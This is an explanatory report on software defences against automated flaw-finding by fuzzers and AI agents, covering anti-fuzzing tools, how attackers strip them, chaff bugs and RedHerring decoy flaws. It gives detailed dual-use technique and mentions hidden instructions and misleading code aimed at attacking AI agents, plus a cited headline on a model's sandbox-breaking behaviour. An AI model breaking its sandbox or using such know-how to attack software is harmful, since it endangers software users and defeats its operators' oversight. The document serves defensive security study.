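# Defending software against automated vulnerability discovery

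## How automated tools find software flaws, and where a defender can interfere

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of programs to find security flaws in other programs. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not, such as leak a password or run the attacker's commands. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw. Researchers who only want to show that a suspected flaw is real usually stop before writing an exploit and produce a proof of concept, often a malformed file that crashes the program. Once the software's maintainers learn of the flaw, they write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and users then have to install the patch.

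A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about. After they publish a patch, it becomes an N-day, which can be more dangerous. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the patch shows attackers where the mistake was while many machines still run the old version. Details of an exploit can also leak before a patch is ready, as happened in October 2026 with PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites. In *Black October*, Sundararajan cites an estimate from the head of the network company Cloudflare that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

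Patching removes only the flaws that somebody has found. A defender can also interfere with the search itself. Every attacker has a search budget, which is the time, computing or money available for one target. If the defender makes the attacker waste some of that budget, less is left for finding real flaws.

### How a fuzzer searches

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Its advantage is the number of inputs it can try, which depends on how long each run takes. A single processor core can complete 86 million runs in a day if each takes a millisecond, but fewer than nine million if each takes ten milliseconds.

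Purely random inputs would waste most of those runs, so the popular fuzzers use coverage, a record of which parts of the code an input has reached, to decide what to try next. The loop goes like this:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, which at the start holds a few ordinary files.
2. It changes that input, for instance by flipping bits or deleting a stretch of the file.
3. It runs the program on the result and notes which branches of the code the run takes.
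4. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. If the program crashed or hung, the fuzzer saves the input for later examination. Then it starts again.

*Fuzzification* (Jung, Hu and colleagues, 2019) traces this design to the empirical observations that inputs covering more of the code are more likely to expose bugs, and that an input that once opened a new path is a good starting point for opening another. The fuzzer doesn't need to understand the program, but it does need fast runs and an accurate record of coverage, and a defender can interfere with both. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, keeps its record in a 64-kilobyte table, so different branches can share an entry. A one-megabyte table would reduce this overlap but lower AFL's performance by 30%.

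Random changes also rarely get past exact comparisons. If a program rejects every file whose first four bytes do not match a fixed value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Taint analysis traces which input bytes decide a branch, so the fuzzer can concentrate on those. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns, collects the conditions along a path and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them. It handles complicated conditions well, but it is slow, and each new branch can double the number of paths. Static analysis examines the code without running it and reports patterns that often cause errors, such as copying data into a buffer without checking its length. It can cover code that no test input reaches, but someone has to confirm the warnings.

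### How an AI agent searches

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent searches for flaws by alternately forming suspicions and testing them. An agent that has the source code reads until something looks wrong, such as a length that the program takes from a file and never checks. It then traces whether outside input can reach that spot, runs the program, and tries to build an input that triggers the mistake. If the program crashes in the expected place, the agent has a proof of concept. Otherwise, it revises or drops the suspicion. If the target is a live web service whose code the agent cannot read, it sends requests and reasons from the replies. In the paper's measurements, testing a suspicion cost about eleven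 times as much as forming one.

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described a search that shows how flexible the loop can be. The company's model Claude Opus 4.6 was looking for flaws in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. It tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither turned up anything significant. It then read the project's change history, noticed a security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. This quickly led it to build a file that crashed the program.

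The model only produces text, including requests to run commands. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies the tools, runs those commands and returns the results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple harness. The model first ranks the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting flaws. The harness assigns each agent, or running copy of the model, a different file, starting with the most promising, so that hundreds of agents do not report the same flaw. It then starts an isolated container that holds the program and its source code, and gives the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. A final agent reads each report and filters out trivial findings. A separate tool, AddressSanitizer, detects illegal uses of memory, which makes it hard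 for the model to report a crash that did not happen.

A defender's misleading text in a source file acts on the model, which has to interpret it. The attacker can often respond with ordinary programming work on the harness, such as adding a filter or a second opinion. Searches also still depend on luck. Carlini and colleagues paid just under $20,000 for a thousand runs, one of which found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. That run cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it in advance.

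Agents and fuzzers miss different things. CGIF, a library for GIF images, set aside space on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that the compression method inserts an extra marker when its symbol table fills up, so the output can outgrow that space. A fuzzer could exercise every line and branch of CGIF without triggering the necessary sequence. The gap is wider for logic bugs, where the program breaks one of its own rules and may simply return a wrong answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a trial on 21 known logic bugs. Given only the source code, a reviewing agent rediscovered 11, while AI-assisted fuzzing and symbolic execution found none. When the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey, the reviewing agent found 20 and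 the fuzzer found one.

An attacker can also combine fuzzers with models. The agents in the February work had fuzzers among their tools. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a tighter combination, in which a model writes a rule that the program should obey and a fuzzer uses each step towards breaking it as feedback. On two benchmarks, this found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading agents. A defence that stops only fuzzers or only models may therefore leave the other half of such a system working.

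### How much AI search finds at the end of 2026

Progress over the year was fast. In February, Carlini and colleagues reported that they had validated more than 500 high-severity flaws that Claude had found in open-source software. *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in 188 projects, tests whether an agent can produce a proof of concept from a written description of a flaw. The best agents scored about 20% when it launched in June 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, which argues that the field has outgrown the test. In November, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities on Anthropic's own benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The same month, OpenAI announced that its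 GPT-6 Cyber had flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and reproduced 1,726 of them. It had also developed exploits for 948, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of the machine, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*.

Scores on published flaws should be discounted somewhat, since a model may have seen the flaws in its training data. In the trial on logic bugs, Anthropic's researchers checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. Memory does not explain all the results, however. Of nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one when given the code and Mythos 5.2 found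 five.

Newly found flaws avoid that problem, but many remain unpatched. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% as real, a share that includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. The maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The backlog may not last. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November that fixes for the kernel seemed to be arriving faster than new reports. While the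 backlog lasts, a defence that only delays an attacker can give maintainers time to patch a flaw.

### What the defender can see

A defender's options depend first on where the search takes place. Some attackers have their own copy of the program. Jung and colleagues assume the attacker has the released binary, the compiled form that computers run, while the developer keeps the source code and gives trusted testers an unprotected version. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has the full source code and can read, build and run it at will. In both cases, the defender cannot observe the search or adjust the protections while it runs, so every protection has to be in the code before release. The attacker can then take as long as they like to study the protections and try to remove them.

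A live service, such as a bank's website, runs on the defender's computers. An attacker has to send it requests to search it for flaws, and the defender can log those requests, delay them or answer them falsely. An agent without the source code has little besides the answers to reason from. Searching without the code also seems harder. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests agents on 100 web services without showing them any code, and as of 25 November the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. The ranking did not include Mythos 5.2, and a service counts as solved only if the agent completes a four-stage attack, so the figure is not directly comparable with the scores above.

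Many live services run software that anyone can download, such as PHP. An attacker can spend months searching a copy for flaws, then send the service a single request that exploits one. The operator sees that request but none of the search. Monitoring traffic is therefore most useful when the attacker has no copy to search.

When an attacker rents a model from the company that runs it, that company can also observe the attack. The code the model reads, the possible flaws it identifies, and the commands it generates all pass through the company's computers, even if the target is a copy of the software on the attacker's own machine. Anthropic, for example, monitors its models' internal activity for signs of such misuse. An attacker who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, avoids this monitoring.

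### Four aims, and how to measure them

Defences against automated search pursue four aims, often more than one at a time.

| Aim | What the defender tries to do | What tests can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Recognise that a visitor is an automated tool | Share of attackers flagged; false positives, meaning legitimate users wrongly flagged |
| Slow | Make each step of the search cost more | Code reached and crashes found in equal time; extra running time for ordinary users |
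| Mislead | Supply false evidence, so that the tool chases flaws that do not exist or overlooks real ones | Real flaws found on an equal budget; share of the budget spent on decoys |
| Divert | Move the attacker to a decoy system | Share of attackers who go there and stay; whether the real system remains untouched |

Zhang and colleagues survey earlier work that includes an example of each. Researchers have set up honeypots, decoy systems with no legitimate users, to detect AI agents on the open internet. The Mantis system stalls attacking agents with decoys and hidden instructions. Familiar Pattern Attacks rewrite a chosen function so that a model misjudges what the function does. A honey-patch redirects a detected exploit attempt to an unpatched decoy, where the attack appears to succeed.

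Measurements of how much a defense slows or misleads an attacker's tools depend heavily on the attacker's computing budget. If a protected program yields half as many crashes in a day, an attacker with twice the computers may recover much of the difference. Jung and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker with no more resources than the developer's trusted testers. Crashes are also an imperfect measure of danger, since many lead to no exploit. The slowdown for ordinary users is easier to determine, because Jung and colleagues have the developer set a limit on it beforehand, then add as much obstruction as that limit allows.

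## Programs built to resist fuzzers

Anti-fuzzing, the practice of building software so that it is hard to fuzz, began with a deliberate failure built into the BlackBerry. Around 2010, Ollie Whitehouse and Aaron Adams, who worked at the device's maker, Research In Motion, wanted to fuzz its older USB code. For some reason, its developers had made the device fail whenever it received an unexpected value at one point in the USB exchange. This looked like an ordinary crash, so testers wasted time debugging it before they realised it was intentional, according to Whitehouse's *Introduction to Anti-Fuzzing* (2014), published by the security company NCC Group. Over the following years, at least three researchers asked him about it, believing they had found a security flaw.

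Whitehouse proposed doing this systematically. His sample program for Windows intercepts a crash and changes one address in the crash record, so that a minor failure looks as if the attacker has taken control of the program. A developer could also do the reverse and make a serious crash look trivial, so that the attacker's sorting tools give it low priority. He acknowledged that this hides bugs without fixing them. He hoped attackers would find fewer bugs for their money or pick an easier target.

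### Delays, false paths and harder conditions

Fuzzification, a 2019 tool by Jung and colleagues, adds protections to a program while compiling it. Its three parts slow the fuzzer down, disrupt its record of coverage and hinder it from solving difficult conditions.

The first part, SpeedBump, puts delays in code that ordinary users rarely reach. Most of a fuzzer's inputs are malformed, so they often reach error-handling code that a normal file never triggers. To find such code, the tool runs the program on the developer's test files and counts how often each block of code executes. It starts with a 30-millisecond delay in the least-used 3% of blocks, measures how much the program slows down on the test files, and adds more delay until the slowdown reaches the developer's limit. On readelf, a program that displays the contents of compiled files, 30-millisecond delays made AFL more than 50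 times slower.

The placement matters because a delay slows only the runs that reach it. Suppose a program takes 1 millisecond per run and the developer adds a 10-millisecond delay. The average run then takes 1 + 10*p* milliseconds, where *p* is the share of runs that reach the delay.

- Ordinary users reach it in 0.1% of runs. Their average rises to 1.01 milliseconds, a slowdown of 1%.
- A fuzzer reaches it in half of its runs. Its average rises to 6 milliseconds, so it falls from 1,000 runs a second to about 167.

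The attacker can make up for this slowdown by using six times as many processor cores. The developer could lengthen the delay to 100 milliseconds, which would limit the fuzzer to about 20 runs a second but also slow the program by 10% for ordinary users. An attacker with a better supply of valid files would also trigger the delay less often. If only a tenth of the runs triggered the original delay, the fuzzer would still complete 500 runs a second.

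The second part, BranchTrap, gives the fuzzer false signs of progress. Many functions in a compiled program end with the same few machine instructions. BranchTrap makes a function calculate a number from its arguments and use it to choose which of these identical endings to jump to. The program works as before, but a small change in the input now often sends it along a new route. The fuzzer counts this as new coverage and keeps working on that input. The same input must always take the same route, because AFL ignores inputs whose route changes from one run to the next.

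BranchTrap also fills the table in which a fuzzer records coverage. It can add 10,000 to 100,000 branches to one or two rarely used blocks. Once an input reaches those blocks, the added branches take up much of the table, and AFL treats new code as code it has already seen. In a ten-hour run on readelf, AFL found over 1,200 paths when it started with an empty table, but about 700 when the table was already 80% full.

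AntiHybrid, the third part, targets fuzzers that also use taint analysis or symbolic execution. It copies input data one bit at a time through a series of conditions, so taint analysis can no longer trace where the data came from. It also replaces simple comparisons with checksum comparisons. If the original program checks whether a value equals 12345, the protected program compares the value's checksum with a stored one. The program can calculate a checksum quickly, but a solver has to work backwards through it and usually runs out of time.

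### Hidden and fake crashes

A second group, Güler, Aschermann and colleagues (2019), published a similar tool, *AntiFuzz*, at the same conference. They examined 19 bug-finding tools and found that each relied on at least one of four assumptions. Fuzzification attacks three of them: coverage is informative, the program runs quickly, and a solver can handle its conditions. The fourth is that the fuzzer can tell when the program has crashed.

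AntiFuzz uses a hash of the whole input, a digital fingerprint, to choose which fake functions to run, so changing a single bit leads to different fake code. The developer marks where the program rejects bad input, and AntiFuzz adds a pause there, which lasted 750 milliseconds in the tests. It also compares hashes instead of the original values. Finally, it encrypts the entire input and immediately decrypts it, which changes nothing for the program but makes it very hard for an analysis tool to work out which byte affects what.

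Its main addition concerns crashes. When a program makes an illegal memory access, the operating system sends it a signal, and a fuzzer learns of the crash from that signal or from how the program exits. AntiFuzz installs its own handler for these signals and then crashes the program on purpose as it starts. There are two possible outcomes:

- If the handler catches the fake crash, the program carries on. From then on, the handler turns any real crash into a normal-looking exit or a timeout, and the fuzzer doesn't notice it.
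- If another tool intercepts the signal first, the program dies. This happens on every run, whatever the input, so the crashes tell the fuzzer nothing.

AntiFuzz also checks whether a debugger is attached to the program and quits if it finds one. Other researchers went beyond fake crashes by planting bugs, known as Chaff Bugs, that an attacker cannot exploit.

Güler and colleagues also tested whether ordinary obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard for people to understand, would be enough to hide a crash from automated tools. They took a tiny program that crashes on one four-letter input and obfuscated it as heavily as they could. All four tools they tried still found the crash. With AntiFuzz, none of eight tools found it in 100 hours, although each had needed only seconds or minutes on the unprotected version.

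### VALL-NUT and No-Fuzz

*VALL-NUT* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tries to corrupt the fuzzer's collection of inputs instead of adding deliberate delays. The tool looks for transitions between blocks of code that at least 95% of random inputs take and no valid input takes. There it inserts a jump to a random entry in a large table of destinations. Worthless inputs then appear to reach new code, so the fuzzer keeps them. On six test programs, the fuzzer AFL kept 13,000 to 34,000 inputs per program, of which only a few hundred followed distinct real paths.

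VALL-NUT also gives long inputs extra false coverage. Fuzzers normally favor short inputs, because a random change to a short file is more likely to hit a byte that matters. As the files in the collection get longer, more of the changes have no useful effect. The random jumps also waste runs, because AFL runs an input additional times if it behaves differently each time.

No-Fuzz (Zhou, Wang and Zhao, 2022) works mostly by detecting that a fuzzer is running the program. It checks for two signs. The first is that the program takes much longer than usual to move from one block of code to the next, because a fuzzer without the source code has to insert extra instructions to record coverage. When No-Fuzz detects this delay, it pauses the program for a second. It wrongly did so in 0.03% of normal runs on a quiet machine and 0.1% on a busy one. The second sign is how often the program starts. If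 it starts more than 60 times in a minute, No-Fuzz can make it quit. Zhou and colleagues report no false positives for this check, but a script that runs a command-line tool on a folder of several hundred images could plausibly trigger it. They suggest a higher threshold, such as 1,000 starts in five minutes, for developers who want to be careful.

No-Fuzz also needs only one byte for each fake block, while earlier tools needed about nine. It places a strip of harmless instructions before a function and sends each call to a random byte in the strip. Execution can start at any of these bytes, so the fuzzer can count each one as a separate block.

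A narrower trick exploits the emulator that many fuzzers use to run programs whose source code is unavailable. *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation between Real Devices and CPU Emulators* (2021) describes instructions that work on a real processor but fail in the emulator QEMU. Three libraries containing such instructions slowed down by less than 1% for ordinary users, and the fuzzer AFL made no progress on them in 24 hours. The protection lasts only until someone corrects the emulator or the attacker uses a different one.

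### Results from 2019 to 2022

These are each tool's main results, as its own developers measured them.

| Tool | Fuzzers | Targets and time per run | Effect on the fuzzers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzification | AFL, HonggFuzz, QSym | Eight programs, 72 hours | 70% fewer real paths; 93% fewer crashes on four of the programs | 3.7% slower, 62% larger |
| AntiFuzz | AFL, HonggFuzz, VUzzer, QSym | Eight programs, 24 hours | Typically 90–95% less code covered | No measurable slowdown; about 25 MB larger |
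| VALL-NUT | AFL, FairFuzz | Six programs, 24 hours | 34% less code covered; 76% fewer crashes | No measurable slowdown; 1.2 MB larger |
| No-Fuzz | AFL, AFLFast, HonggFuzz, QSym | Eight programs, 24 hours | 63% fewer branches covered | Large programs 3% slower, small ones 148% slower; 1.1–2.4 MB larger |

If fuzzers found crashes at a steady rate, a 93% drop would mean an attacker needed about 14 times as much computing to find the same number. The real figure would be higher, because fuzzers find new crashes more slowly the longer they run.

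The most effective part of Fuzzification depended on the fuzzer. SpeedBump alone reduced the number of paths AFL found by 66%, compared with 23% for BranchTrap alone. AntiHybrid had the largest effect on QSym, which adds symbolic execution to AFL, reducing its paths by 67%. The effect also varied widely between programs. In the image library libjpeg, SpeedBump and BranchTrap could fit only nine blocks within the slowdown limit, and the full protection reduced AFL's paths by just 13%.

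Small programs are harder to protect without slowing them down much, because users run most of their code. Jung and colleagues' protections slowed LAVA-M, a set of four small programs into which researchers had inserted bugs, by an average of 15.9%. The fuzzers VUzzer and QSym then found about two-thirds fewer of those bugs. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, No-Fuzz added 47 milliseconds to small programs that originally ran for an average of 32.

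With AntiFuzz applied to the same LAVA-M programs, no fuzzer reported a bug in 24 hours. The fuzzers may still have triggered bugs, because AntiFuzz hides crashes. The fall in coverage is better evidence that AntiFuzz hinders fuzzers, but it may come largely from the 750-millisecond pause. When Li and colleagues tested AntiFuzz on two programs with the pause switched off, AFL's coverage hardly fell. They were comparing AntiFuzz with their own tool, so they had an interest in the outcome. They could not get Fuzzification to compile, so they used its published figures.

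The benchmark of AntiFuzz's effect on ordinary users was also favourable to it. The test programs calculate a great deal and read few files, so the encryption step hardly slowed them. Güler and colleagues expect a much larger slowdown in programs that mainly read data. They also warn against using the pauses on a public server, since anyone could tie up the server by sending malformed requests.

### Removing the protection

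All four tools assume an attacker who has the protected binary but no source code. Güler and colleagues also assume that this attacker spends no time taking the binary apart by hand, though a real one might. Jung and colleagues tried some standard ways of finding the inserted code. A search for repeated patterns exposed AntiHybrid, whose checksum loops resemble each other, but not BranchTrap or SpeedBump, which generates random calculations using the program's own variables. Automatic removal of unused code didn't work either, because the inserted code is tied to the original through these variables. Jung and colleagues concede that a person working by hand could eventually disable everything, but they expect this to be slow and error-prone. Güler and colleagues think a human analyst could remove their prototype rather easily, and they recommend combining it with obfuscation.

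*Breaking Anti-Fuzzing* (Song and Lee, 2024) describes a way to automate some of this work. Programs usually reject random inputs early, so most of the code that such inputs reach is either fake or unimportant. Song and Lee run random inputs one after another and list the blocks of code that each reaches, until no new ones appear. The fuzzer can then ignore the listed blocks. To expose hidden crashes, they change the operating system so that the program can't catch its own crash signals. They report that these methods defeated both protections in AntiFuzz and exposed most of Fuzzification's fake blocks, but their three-page paper doesn't measure how many bugs a fuzzer could find afterwards.

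The same method might work on VALL-NUT, which inserts its code where nearly all random inputs go. Li and colleagues argue that the random jumps would stop an attacker from mapping the program this way. They cite as evidence that FairFuzz, which concentrates on rarely used branches, still found 74% fewer crashes. But this is a fairly weak test, because FairFuzz wasn't designed to find and remove anti-fuzzing code.

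Zhou and colleagues reply that anti-fuzzing doesn't have to survive expert study, because it is aimed at attackers who fuzz programs in bulk and won't have a person study any single one. This is plausible. Güler and colleagues mention a project that fuzzed 500 popular Linux packages in two days, with almost no manual work, and crashed 29 of them. A modest obstacle might make such a project skip a program. But the argument depends on expert attention being scarce. An AI agent that can disassemble and edit a binary would make it less scarce, and an attacker who has removed the protection can fuzz that version at full speed from then on.

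### What the developer gives up

Anti-fuzzing also hinders the people trying to fix the software. Whitehouse therefore advises developers to leave it out of internal builds. This gives them an advantage over attackers only as long as the unprotected builds and the source code don't leak.

Open-source projects cannot have this advantage, because anyone can compile the program without the protection. These projects include Linux, curl and others in which AI tools have reported many flaws this year.

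Even closed software gets some testing outside the company. Customers run the protected version, so a handler that hides or disguises crashes makes their crash reports less useful. Whitehouse suggests storing the true details in encrypted form so that the developer can recover them. Independent researchers may waste time on fake crashes, publish false reports that harm the product's reputation, or stop looking. Güler and colleagues advise projects that get a lot of help from such researchers either not to use AntiFuzz or to give the ones they trust an unprotected copy.

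### Newer fuzzers and AI agents

The fuzzers in the table are now several years old. The most direct recent test is *AntiBench*, a poster from early 2026 by Yoshioka, Konishi and colleagues. They rebuilt one technique from each of the four tools, placed each one in different parts of four programs, and ran AFL++, the successor to AFL, for three hours. Coverage fell by no more than about 8%, and by much less on some programs.

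This is far below the earlier results, but the two aren't directly comparable because the older tests ran for at least 24 hours and usually combined several techniques, while Yoshioka and colleagues tested their own versions of the techniques one at a time. The poster gives clearer evidence on placement. Code placed in rarely used or error-handling paths slowed ordinary use 100 to 1,000 times less than code placed at random, which supports a basic idea behind SpeedBump and VALL-NUT.

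Other work suggests that newer fuzzers still have the weaknesses that these tools exploit. *Execution Divergence Graphs* (Lin and Tippenhauer, 2026) guides a fuzzer by comparing the instructions that a program executes from one run to the next. This helps a little with obfuscated programs. On an obfuscated version of the compression program lz4, the fuzzer reached an average of 228 branches in 12 hours, against 214 for an unguided one. Lin and Tippenhauer expect that fake paths would still mislead it, because they create real differences between runs, but did not test this. *TEPHRA* (Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler, 2025) tested 31 current fuzzers on small programs with a single obstacle each. All of them had trouble with some obstacles, such as comparisons of decimal numbers or text. The programs contained no anti-fuzzing code, but the result suggests that hard conditions like AntiHybrid's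 could still hinder a modern fuzzer.

None of these studies ran an AI agent against a protected program, so the effect on agents can only be inferred. It is probably small. Jung and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who look for flaws by analysing a program's logic, as an agent does when it reads code. A pause of 750 milliseconds makes a fuzzer that needs millions of runs impractically slow, but it adds only 75 seconds in total for an agent that runs the program a hundred times to check suspected flaws. False coverage doesn't affect an agent that isn't measuring coverage.

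Hidden crashes could be more of a nuisance, since an agent often relies on a crash to confirm that a flaw is real. But the agent can read the crash handler's code, and Song and Lee's change to the operating system would help an agent as much as a fuzzer. Hashed comparisons hide values such as the opening bytes of a file format, but any valid sample file contains those bytes.

Anti-fuzzing could be more useful against agents than this suggests, for two reasons. First, many agents run fuzzers, and the protection may slow that part of their search. Second, an agent examining a closed-source program has to read machine code, and the inserted calculations give it more to read, though obfuscation designed to mislead language models is a more direct way to hinder that reading. To measure either effect, researchers could give the same agent a protected and an unprotected build of one closed-source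 program, with an equal budget for each, and count the real flaws it finds.

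## Decoy flaws planted in source code

A defender can plant decoy flaws, code that looks vulnerable but that nobody can exploit, to give an AI agent more to test. The pauses and false coverage that hinder a fuzzer have little effect on an agent that reads code and then tests a few dozen suspected flaws. Planting decoys is an older idea than AI agents, and its first version targeted the people who turn crashes into exploits.

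### Chaff Bugs

*Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) proposed filling a program with thousands of bugs that can crash it but do nothing worse. The name comes from the strips of foil that military aircraft drop to confuse enemy radar. An attacker who finds a crash still has to work out whether it is exploitable, which in 2018 was slow and mostly manual. If nearly every crash is unexploitable, the attacker wastes most of that effort.

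The tool extends LAVA, a system that inserts bugs into programs so that researchers can test fuzzers on them. It runs the program on sample files and looks for input bytes that the program reads but hardly uses to make decisions. An attacker can change these bytes without sending the program down a different path. The tool uses some of them as a trigger, so that the bug goes off only if they match a fixed value and ordinary files leave it alone. Others supply the data for an overflow, which writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Hu and colleagues make the overflow harmless in one of two ways:

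- They control what it hits. The tool places a variable that the program never uses right after the buffer, and the overflow can reach only that variable. To hide this, the tool passes the variable's value back through several other functions, none of which does anything with it.
- They control what it writes. The overflow hits sensitive data, such as the address where the program should continue after a function ends, but can only write a zero there. One piece of code clears the upper half of the attacker's number and another piece, elsewhere in the program, clears the lower half. The program then crashes. To rule out an exploit, the attacker has to find both pieces and check that no other path leads to the bug with a more dangerous number.

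Hu and colleagues confirmed 6,223 such bugs in the web server nginx, 3,169 in the audio library libFLAC and 93,218 in file, a utility that identifies file types. The programs still handled their normal test files correctly. In a separate test with about 1,000 bugs in each program, AFL ran for 24 hours and found 350 in file, 315 in libFLAC and 55 in nginx. It reported the 315 libFLAC bugs as 1,275 different crashes, which would give an attacker more to sort through. A popular tool for judging crashes rated all 2,864 inserted bugs as exploitable or probably exploitable. But such tools tend to rate doubtful crashes as exploitable, and Hu and colleagues did not test how long a person would take to recognise a bug as a decoy.

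Hu and colleagues admit several limits. Anyone can trigger the crashes, so the method suits only programs where a crash hurts nobody but the attacker, such as a web server that restarts failed processes or a command-line tool that handles one file at a time. The bugs belong only in the released binary, because few developers would work on deliberately broken source code and a later change could make a harmless bug exploitable. Whether the bugs are harmless also depends on how a particular compiler and memory allocator arrange data, and Hu and colleagues concede that they may have missed a dangerous case. Adding more bugs also slows the program down, since it has to check more triggers.

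No attempt was made to disguise the chaff bugs as natural ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on programs containing bugs inserted mostly by LAVA, and found large differences between inserted and natural bugs. In three of the programs, 172 of 204 inserted bugs lay at most one branch away from code that fuzzers usually reach within an hour. The fuzzers found none of the 50 known real bugs in the test programs, although many of those needed a memory checker or command-line options that the experiments did not use. An attacker could therefore set aside crashes near easily reached code and start with the deeper ones. Fixed trigger values also help distinguish chaff, since natural bugs rarely depend on one fixed value. Given a list of the constants in each program, AFL found 655 of 861 inserted bugs, compared with 15 without it. An attacker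 could use the same list to recognise chaff.

### Testing a suspicion costs more than forming one

RedHerring, a tool that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, plants flaws that never crash the program. It is designed for attackers who have the source code, and it wastes the agent's effort earlier, while the agent is still trying to confirm a suspected flaw.

Zhang and colleagues first measured how an agent spends its time. They recorded 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for flaws, then had the same model label each step. Testing suspicions took 73.8% of the running time and forming them took 7.3%. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions and started testing 24 of them. Agents abandoned 63% of these tests before reaching a conclusion. Testing one suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming one. The researchers counted steps that fit both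 categories as testing, so 73.8% is an upper limit and the true ratio may be below 11.1. They also studied only one model, and a model better at building proofs of concept might divide its time differently.

An agent with more suspicions than time has to choose which ones to test, and every hour it spends on a false one is lost to the real ones. A defender can exploit this without knowing where the real flaws are. Zhang and colleagues write the expected cost of a decoy to the agent as:

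E[C] = Pr(verify) × E[C | verify]

C is the effort the agent spends on the decoy. Pr(verify) is the chance that it tests the decoy, and E[C | verify] is the average effort it spends if it does. Suppose an agent tests a certain kind of decoy 80% of the time and needs ten minutes to dismiss it. The expected loss is eight minutes, so five such decoys would use up 40 minutes of a three-hour search. A more elaborate decoy might take 20 minutes to dismiss, but if it looks so odd that the agent tests it only 30% of the time, the expected loss falls to six minutes. A good decoy therefore has to look ordinary and be hard to rule out.

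### How RedHerring builds a decoy

RedHerring bases its decoys on real flaws so that they look genuine. It starts from an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and uses the crash report and the patch to identify the functions that carried the attacker's input to the point where the program failed. A language model then rewrites these functions as a template, leaving out the original project's details. The collection has 75 templates of 2 to 12 functions each.

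A coding agent then adapts a template to the target project's naming style and attaches it to a function that handles outside input. The real code connects to the copied flaw through a single "if" statement whose condition is never true, so the flawed code never runs. In one example, the agent added six functions to the network analyser Wireshark, all modelled on a flaw in the compression library c-blosc2.

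The defender has to be certain that the condition is never true, but an attacker who reads the same condition must not be able to prove this easily. An obvious contradiction, such as requiring a number to be both above five and below three, would not delay an agent for long, so RedHerring uses problems from cryptography that are easy to solve with a secret and hard without it.

### A condition that no input satisfies

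One version of the condition squares a number *x* from the input and checks whether dividing the result by a fixed number *N* leaves a remainder of *A* (*x*² ≡ *A* mod *N*). Both *N* and *A* appear in the source code, but the defender keeps *N*'s two prime factors secret.

When *N* = 77 = 7 × 11 and *A* = 6, there is no solution. If *x*² left a remainder of 6 when divided by 77, then *x*² − 6 would be a multiple of 77, and so of 7. Then *x*² would also leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, but the only remainders squares leave when divided by 7 are 0, 1, 2 and 4.

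For large primes, there are too many possible remainders to list, so the defender uses Euler's criterion, which applies to any odd prime *p* that does not divide *A*. The defender raises *A* to the power (*p* − 1)/2 and divides the result by *p*. The remainder is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as *A*, and *p* − 1 if none does.

- For 7, 6³ = 216 = 30 × 7 + 6. The remainder is 6, which is 7 − 1.
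- For 11, 6⁵ = 7,776 = 706 × 11 + 10. The remainder is 10, which is 11 − 1.

So 6 is a non-square modulo both primes. One prime would be enough to rule out a solution, but RedHerring needs *A* to be a non-square modulo both to hide this, because anyone can calculate the Jacobi symbol from *A* and *N* without knowing the primes. The symbol is the product of the results for the two primes, counting a square as 1 and a non-square as −1. If the defender chose *A* = 2, which is a square modulo 7 but not modulo 11, the symbol would be −1 and anyone could tell that there is no solution. For *A* = 6 it is (−1) × (−1) = 1, the same as for a true square such as 4.

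If *N* = 77, an attacker can try every *x*. RedHerring's *N* has 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, which is too large for that. The best known general method is to factor *N* into its two primes, the problem that RSA encryption relies on being hard. The defender already knows the primes and can apply Euler's criterion to each in a fraction of a second.

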